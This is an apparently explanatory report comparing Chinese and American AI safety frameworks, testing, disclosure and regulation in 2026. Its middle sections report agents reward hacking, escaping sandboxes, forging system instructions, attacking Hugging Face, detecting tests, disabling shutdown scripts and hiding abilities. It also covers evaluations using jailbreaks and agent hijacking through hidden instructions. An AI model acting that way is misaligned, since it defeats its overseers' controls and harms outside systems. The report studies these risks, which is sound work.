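In July, the White House was reportedly considering restrictions on advanced Chinese models, including making American companies that host them liable for harm. Others in Washington discussed banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that show where they come from. Cheung and Wang argue that the government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of advanced closed models, but not published ones.

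An American ban would do little to delay attackers from getting a new ability. Criminals could still download the files elsewhere, while law-abiding American companies would lose a cheap model that some use for defence. Lawfare contributors oppose an outright ban partly for that reason.

Other proposals aim to give developers an American alternative. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting the leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Either plan would make American release practice more like China's.

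Chinese limits on publishing weights could delay when open-weight models reach a given capability, but perhaps not by much. In Raschka's December figures, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is roughly how long the delay would have been if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing weights. The delay could grow over time, since some American open models build on Chinese ones, but a delay of much more than three months would probably require both countries to restrict open weights.

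## Do Chinese and American developers take the same safety precautions?

The leading American developers publish more detailed safety policies and more test results than their Chinese rivals. In June 2026, three of the best-known Chinese developers still had not published a policy on dangerous capabilities. But over the following months, several Chinese companies delayed, weakened or withheld models that could have helped attackers. American companies had already softened their promises to stop if the risks grew too large. Developers in the two countries now handle cyber risk more similarly than they did a year earlier, but they still differ widely in testing and disclosure.

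### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for models that might become dangerous. The developer names the capabilities it is concerned about, explains how it will test for them, and commits to precautions if a model reaches a threshold. Deciding this early matters because a company will find it harder to be strict once it has a finished model to sell.

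OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it removes an important obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The upper threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, since such a model could do damage before its release.

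The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese counterpart, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in 2025. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers). Each risk has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable danger. For self-replication, for example, a developer can release a model that is below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. When researchers applied the framework to leading models in 2025, some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one.

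The two frameworks have similar designs, but OpenAI wrote its rules for its own models, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow theirs. Even so, OpenAI's rules are not very strict, because its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by an American non-profit, want OpenAI to remove that power.

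### Who has made commitments?

METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, none of them Chinese. Nine are American, and the others are from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The number of companies with such a policy more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so Chinese companies were not adopting a practice that was spreading quickly elsewhere.

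In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one in May 2024 when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Companies that signed agreed to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed a set of safety commitments at home, through China's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw this as a sign of convergence. The promises resemble those made in Seoul,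 but they don't require a company to name thresholds in advance, so a company could keep all of them without deciding what would make it hold back a model.

One explanation is that Chinese companies leave such decisions to the government. A company has less need for a voluntary policy if officials can order it to withdraw a product, at least for risks that officials already regulate. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized this approach to highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

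Moonshot came closest to stating a threshold in October 2026. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it wrote that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Unlike OpenAI's limit, this one depends on how good other models are, not on how much damage Moonshot's model could do. If the frontier includes closed American models, Moonshot could keep releasing more dangerous models without exceeding its limit, as long as they stayed behind the American ones.

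ByteDance also created a safety department that autumn, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A department can greatly improve safety without publishing anything, but outsiders then have no public commitment to check the company's conduct against.

### Testing before release

American developers generally run more tests for dangerous capabilities than Chinese ones, and some give outside experts access to models before release. But the developer usually decides what the results mean. The news site Transformer objects in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that outside testers may be unable to verify that a model is safe, and that companies don't have to listen if the testers are worried.

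The US government became more involved in the summer of 2026. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and then released it to the public on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with the earlier directive to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of the caution in American releases that year therefore came from the government rather than the companies' own frameworks.

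CAICT, a state-affiliated institute, does the most regular safety testing in China. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to persuade companies to take part, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In July 2025 CAICT rated the risks of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, but it kept most of the results anonymous, so customers can't use those scores to choose between models, though developers can still learn from them.

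The early versions mostly covered content, resistance to attack and particular uses of AI. In February 2026 CAICT added a section on frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). American developers test for much the same things, so the two countries' tests are becoming more alike.

It is less clear whether Chinese companies run such tests before they publish their weights. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* criticises DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without documenting any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some privately. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It used its two-week delay to have vetted security partners evaluate the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains.

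More testing doesn't always give better information, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and might behave differently afterwards. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Chinese models show this awareness, but that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score in the comparison, at nearly 80%. Clement Neo, whose company Neo Research ran the tests, thinks the difference is that Anthropic and other Western laboratories have invested heavily in research on the problem. That investment is a reason to expect American developers to solve the problem sooner, but for now models' awareness of testing makes both countries' results less reliable.

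### What developers reveal

CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to attack. Two months later, Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3. It also published a list of software flaws the model had found, then took it down. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai now plans to publish new findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as evidence that the government controls how much a company can disclose.

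Chinese developers have been more open in their technical papers. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched their 2026 papers for accounts of misbehaviour by AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. He found reward hacking everywhere. This is when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developer wanted, for example by searching the internet for the answer to a programming problem.

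Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems in early tests. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all described agents using the network access in their sandboxes (isolated test environments) to look for answers outside. DeepSeek gave the most detail, reporting that its model found other ways to reach the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. MiniMax discussed reward hacking in mathematics and chatbots but did not say whether its agents had left their sandboxes.

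In a September paper, Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but Alibaba had little to gain from reporting that its own model did so too. The paper did not measure how many attempts succeeded.

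None of these papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly configured sandbox or attacked another organisation. Kimi K3's widely reported escape isn't a clear exception. The American company Frontier Security, which was testing K3 in an environment from UK AISI, concluded that the model lacked sufficient cyber controls, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). But Colville points out that the sandbox was misconfigured and let K3 reach several websites, including GitHub, which it accessed.

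Publicly known incidents aren't enough to show that Chinese agents behave better than American ones. Chinese companies have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public, so a worse incident could have happened without outsiders hearing of it. American companies don't have a general duty to tell the public either. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

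### What independent tests show

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much a model's safeguards can vary with the kind of request. CAISI first made 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. It then repeated them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

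CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step, over as many as 300 messages. These did not announce a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards therefore gave little protection against an attacker who described the job in neutral technical language. (Kimi K3's safeguards were no better at this.)

CAISI tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but far more, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so the test measured how readily the models answered, not how useful the answers would be.

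The results were better for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's instructions. CAISI tested this in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, using four attacker tasks and 31 publicly known attacks. It picked the best attack for each situation in one set of scenarios, then tried those attacks in another set. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

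CAISI then used an automated system to keep generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This finding is tentative, partly because the second test covered only one attacker task.

CAISI tested the American models with the same filters that ordinary customers get. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, as anyone who downloads the weights could. This is a reasonable way to measure how easily someone could misuse each model, but a poor way to compare how carefully the companies trained them. Z.ai may have filters on its own service, which CAISI didn't test, and their absence could explain some of the difference in biology. The American models' safety advantage against a determined attacker may also be larger than these results suggest, because people with the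 weights can remove a model's refusals altogether.

A newer set of tests separates country from openness a little better. Gray Swan, an American AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December, with 17 benchmarks for leading models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time.

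According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, open-weight models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, but two closed American models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), did worse still. American companies had both the best and the worst results, so a developer's country is a poor guide to how its models did.

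Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, which compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The figure for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon was 2.3%. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, *p*, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.943

which gives *p* ≈ 17% for the Nvidia model. The same calculation gives less than 0.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. Attacks differ in strength, so the true chances vary, but the gap between these two American models is enormous. Open-weight models generally did worse on this test. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, a simple comparison of countries would blame Chinese developers for a problem that American developers of open models share.

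Concordia AI has tracked models from both countries since 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first version of its platform, which covered 15 leading developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI calculates a risk index for each model from what it can do and how safely it behaves.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These indices can rise even if no developer becomes less careful, because a more capable model with the same safeguards is riskier. The new version of the platform may also explain some of the increase. The increase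 is better evidence that safeguards aren't keeping up with capabilities than that either country is doing worse.

### What a safety index measures

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave every American company except xAI a higher overall grade than every Chinese company. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

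Seven experts assigned the grades, using 37 indicators in six areas. They included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The experts relied mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to respond.

Critics of AI safety indices argue that they reward disclosure more than safety, and the Future of Life Institute partly agrees. Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the Institute noted that it was scoring companies on norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. It also acknowledges that outsiders often can't distinguish a company with poor safety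 from one that says little about it.

One way to test the criticism is to average the grades. The averages below use the usual American scale, where A is 4, B is 3, C is 2, D is 1 and F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point.

| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
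| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The American lead almost disappears in current harms, the area that depends most on how models and products behave. This area covers safety benchmark results, privacy, watermarking and past incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− in it, better than Meta and xAI. The lead is largest in risk assessment, where a company can hardly get a good grade without publishing something about its tests.

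The critics therefore have a point, but the grades are an imperfect basis for comparison. Letter grades are coarse, so companies that both received an F may still differ. The panel also marked down American companies in the current harms category for their military work, which has little to do with whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Disclosure is also useful in its own right, because outsiders can't find mistakes in tests they never see.

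The index doesn't show Chinese companies catching up. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Z.ai fell from D to D− and DeepSeek fell from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D−. OpenAI and xAI also fell, and only Meta improved. The summer edition uses evidence only up to 3 June, so it doesn't reflect the worst American incidents or the changes Chinese companies made in the autumn.

### American promises, incidents and pauses

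Anthropic introduced the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, pledging to pause if its models reached a dangerous level before it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. If so, it would lose customers and influence without making the world much safer. The argument against it is that competition is what tempts a company to take risks, so a pledge that lapses when competition is close is weakest when people most need its protection.

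The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors as the reason. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". American frameworks, which describe tests and safeguards, still contain more than Chinese companies have published. But American companies have now largely withdrawn the promise to pause, which was one of the most important differences between having a framework and not having one.

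The remaining precautions could fail too. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which their models got past security controls during tests and attacked outside systems, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents got out through an internal software-download tool that had internet access, then attacked Hugging Face. Colville reports that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary cause. Chinese developers describe the same behaviour in their papers.

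Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models.

These pauses show that American companies will still accept some delay, even without a binding promise. But they came after agents had reached places they shouldn't have, and a framework is meant to make companies act before that happens. The pauses were also temporary. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and brought in outside testers who work more closely with the company, whom Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*.

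No Chinese company has announced a comparable pause in training. This could mean that Chinese companies had no incident as serious, that their models were less able to cause one, or that they paused without announcing it.

### Removing skills or restricting access

Chinese developers took a different kind of precaution in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the model's general programming skills. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, though perhaps for business reasons, as with its earlier closed models.

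Companies had practical reasons to worry. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

To test its changes, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that kept the cyber material. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own benchmark and the other version scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express. The changes doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow an attacker down but wouldn't stop one who kept trying. K3.1 Pro also still scored higher than its predecessor, so it is more dangerous than the model it replaced. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

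American developers mostly leave their models able to exploit security flaws and restrict who can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at this. Defenders can then use the models' full ability, and the company can cut off a customer who misuses it. A company that publishes its weights can't control who uses the model, so it has to make the model itself safer before release. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called Moonshot's approach a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Someone with enough computing power and suitable data could probably train some of the missing skills back in.

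### Is either side moving towards the other?

Chinese companies moved closer to American practice on cyber risk between August and November 2026, when several of them began to delay or weaken models that could help attackers.

The Chinese government's draft export controls probably encouraged this, since they would ban exports of some AI tools for attacking infrastructure and government networks. But they can't be the whole cause. Z.ai announced its delay two months before the ministries published the draft. Moonshot announced its changes about a week after the draft came out, but filtering training data takes much longer than that. Moonshot must have decided on the changes before the draft was published, though it may have known what officials were planning.

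The Chinese companies chose different precautions from the American ones, which suggests that they did not simply copy them. More likely, their models had become good enough at hacking to create the same problem that American companies had faced a few months earlier. If so, Chinese companies lag in safety practice as they do in capabilities, and they may adopt more precautions as their models improve.

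American companies have also narrowed the gap, by withdrawing their promises to pause. But they restricted access to their strongest models more tightly in 2026 than in 2025, and they stopped some training after the summer's incidents. Outsiders can no longer hold them to a commitment to pause, so they have more freedom to decide case by case, as Chinese companies already do.

Testing and disclosure have changed less. CAICT's benchmark now covers dangers that American developers also test for, but Chinese companies publish far fewer results. Moonshot's October statement falls well short of a full framework.

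Biology will be a better test of whether Chinese safety practice is changing generally or only in cybersecurity. The changes that Moonshot and Tencent announced in the autumn concerned hacking, and GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. If a Chinese developer weakened or withheld a model because of its biological abilities, it would be acting before any well-known attack had forced it to.

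## What do the two governments require of AI developers?

China requires companies to test and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and most of the tests concern what it might say. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither country requires a developer to show before release that its model can't help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

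### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so translators have to choose. It becomes "cybersecurity" in the official English name of National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the main Chinese body for AI safety standards, but "safety" in the official English title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). ChinAI avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

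TC260's framework covers a wide range of AI risks, including false answers, stolen model weights and models that do not shut down when told to. It also lists foreign export controls, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials would normally treat these as separate subjects.

China's regulation of AI began with control of information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which already policed online content, introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, then for deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. Until recently, regulation focused mainly on registration, content moderation and data, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026).

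### Registering a chatbot in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to register any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes most general chatbots. A company that builds an app on another company's registered model can use a simpler procedure.

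The measures apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a dangerous model for internal research without registering it.

Under TC260's technical requirements from February 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Staff check the chatbot's answers to a sample of 1,000, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The company also prepares questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300.

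A chatbot could pass both tests by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. To prevent this, TC260 requires another set of questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5% of them.

These thresholds suit ordinary users better than determined ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of forbidden questions, the most that TC260 allows. If a user tries ten wordings and each has the same independent chance of working, the chance of at least one answer is

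1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

That may be tolerable for a rude joke about a politician, but it would be a poor standard for instructions on making a pathogen, which the tests weren't designed to address. AI Safety in China found that China's first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, still focused on current harms rather than frontier risks.

The company submits its test results to the provincial office of the CAC, which also examines the chatbot and passes the application to Beijing. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, so customers can't tell how well a registered chatbot did.

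A company that fails has to change its model and apply again. An employee of a Hangzhou start-up told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that his company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. After launch, the CAC can still order a company to correct its service or suspend it.

### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, binding rules have also required Chinese companies to label AI-generated content. The companies must add a hidden label to the file's metadata, and a visible one where people could mistake the content for human work.

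China's rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026 and ban virtual partners for minors. A December 2025 draft would also have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

Agents are harder to regulate this way because the danger comes from what they do. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy also says users should keep the final decision.

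The document is a set of "implementation opinions", a type of policy that usually guides officials and carries no penalties of its own, although news reports call its provisions requirements. A binding version may come later, as China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

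Chinese agencies have dealt with urgent problems by issuing warnings. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in early 2026, the industry ministry warned of security flaws in some versions. The national cybersecurity response team then warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. Concordia AI reports that the Ministry of State Security later published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on OpenClaw. TC260 also drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

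### Guidance and official tests

The CAC has been slow to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It has worked more through TC260, which has released a new edition of its safety framework every year since 2024.

The framework is voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) treats the 2025 edition as a guide to official thinking because the CAC helped draft it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC also oversaw version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week.

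Version 3.0 has a detailed appendix on agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the appendix's advice to managing staff. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its riskiest actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running.

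TC260 shares the concern that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but its framework also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily inspect or adjust theirs. The first criticism matters more for China because its companies publish the weights of most of their best models, but TC260 doesn't recommend that they keep the weights private.

China's preparations for AI emergencies are mostly voluntary too. A standards body published response guidelines in 2025 that set out procedures but mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that year, but the clause created no new legal duties.

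CAICT tests models for dangers that registration largely misses. AI Safety in China reports that in CAICT's 2025 assessment of 15 Chinese coding models, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to bypass their safeguards. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

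Companies don't have to pass CAICT's tests before releasing a model, and the subjects CAICT covers have changed over time. Its first benchmark, in 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but by early 2025 CAICT was publishing results only on hallucinations. It included frontier risks again in February 2026, though Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them.

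### How do Chinese officials rank extreme risks?

CAICT published its own ranking of AI risks in November 2025, based on each risk's severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence "medium-low priority" because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries as medium priority because it considered them less severe but much more likely.

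This order depends on how much weight likelihood gets. If loss of control would do a million times as much harm as a serious data leak but were 10,000 times less likely in a given year, its expected harm would still be 100 times as great. CAICT could reasonably answer that nobody knows these numbers and that regulators can do more about leaks today. It did recommend monitoring and preparing for loss of control.

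The same report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. This was surprising because Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, had publicly warned about such misuse at the World AI Conference in July 2025 (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). Three days after CAICT's report, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

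Senior Chinese leaders have also spoken about safety for some time. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, called uncontrolled AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. AI Safety in China reports that he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence.

President Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026 and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. His words are close to an official slogan that AI Safety in China translates as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The slogan could mean that people should control machines or that the state should control the technology, so his words are weak evidence of how much he worries about AI escaping human control.

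Chinese statements after the summer's incidents were more specific. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that leave their sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later, TC260's Framework 3.0 described models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside systems to improve their scores. It also warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, perhaps faster than people could foresee or control.

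Some of this concern is about American models. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. A Chinese official could therefore take AI risk more seriously without wanting stricter rules for Chinese developers.

CAICT's ranking is probably out of date, since events in 2026 made some kinds of loss of control look much less remote. But officials have so far responded with only guidance and a draft standard. China also has no comprehensive AI law, though the government announced plans for one in 2023. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend development of systems that threaten human survival. He accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive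 law yet.

### Launching a frontier model in the United States

American companies don't need to register frontier models with the federal government or pass a test before releasing them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Federal safety testing is voluntary. A developer can let CAISI examine its model before release, but CAISI has no legal power to block the launch. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, as National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* explains.

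On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for "artificial intelligence". They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company has missed or ignored, if the company gives it enough access.

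The US federal government can constrain AI developers even without an AI law. It restricted Anthropic's strongest models and had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. Officials can act quickly this way, but developers have no published safety standard they can use to predict when officials will step in.

### What the states require

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those that earn over $500 million a year. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model helping with biological weapons, carrying out a cyberattack largely by itself, or escaping its developer's control.

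A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out its thresholds and precautions. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally and protects employees who report serious dangers.

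California's law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days, so the law would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.5% of the $200 million it costs to train a frontier open-weight model.

The compute threshold also leaves out every Chinese model known by October 2026, even GLM-5.3, which is good at writing working attacks. A compute threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build capable models with less compute.

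New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the state legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits that ban and is much closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which would give outsiders a way to check whether a company follows its own policy.

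Many state laws deal with more ordinary harms. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to follow a protocol when users talk about suicide and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Another California law requires large providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. These rules resemble China's, probably because both governments are responding to the same complaints about deepfakes and teenagers who become attached to chatbots.

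U.S. state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States can also enforce their laws. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, and that more than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large models.

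### Could Congress replace the state laws?

The White House has tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Two months later his administration called a Utah safety bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does.

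Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led efforts to reach a compromise in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, from June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers models above 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand.

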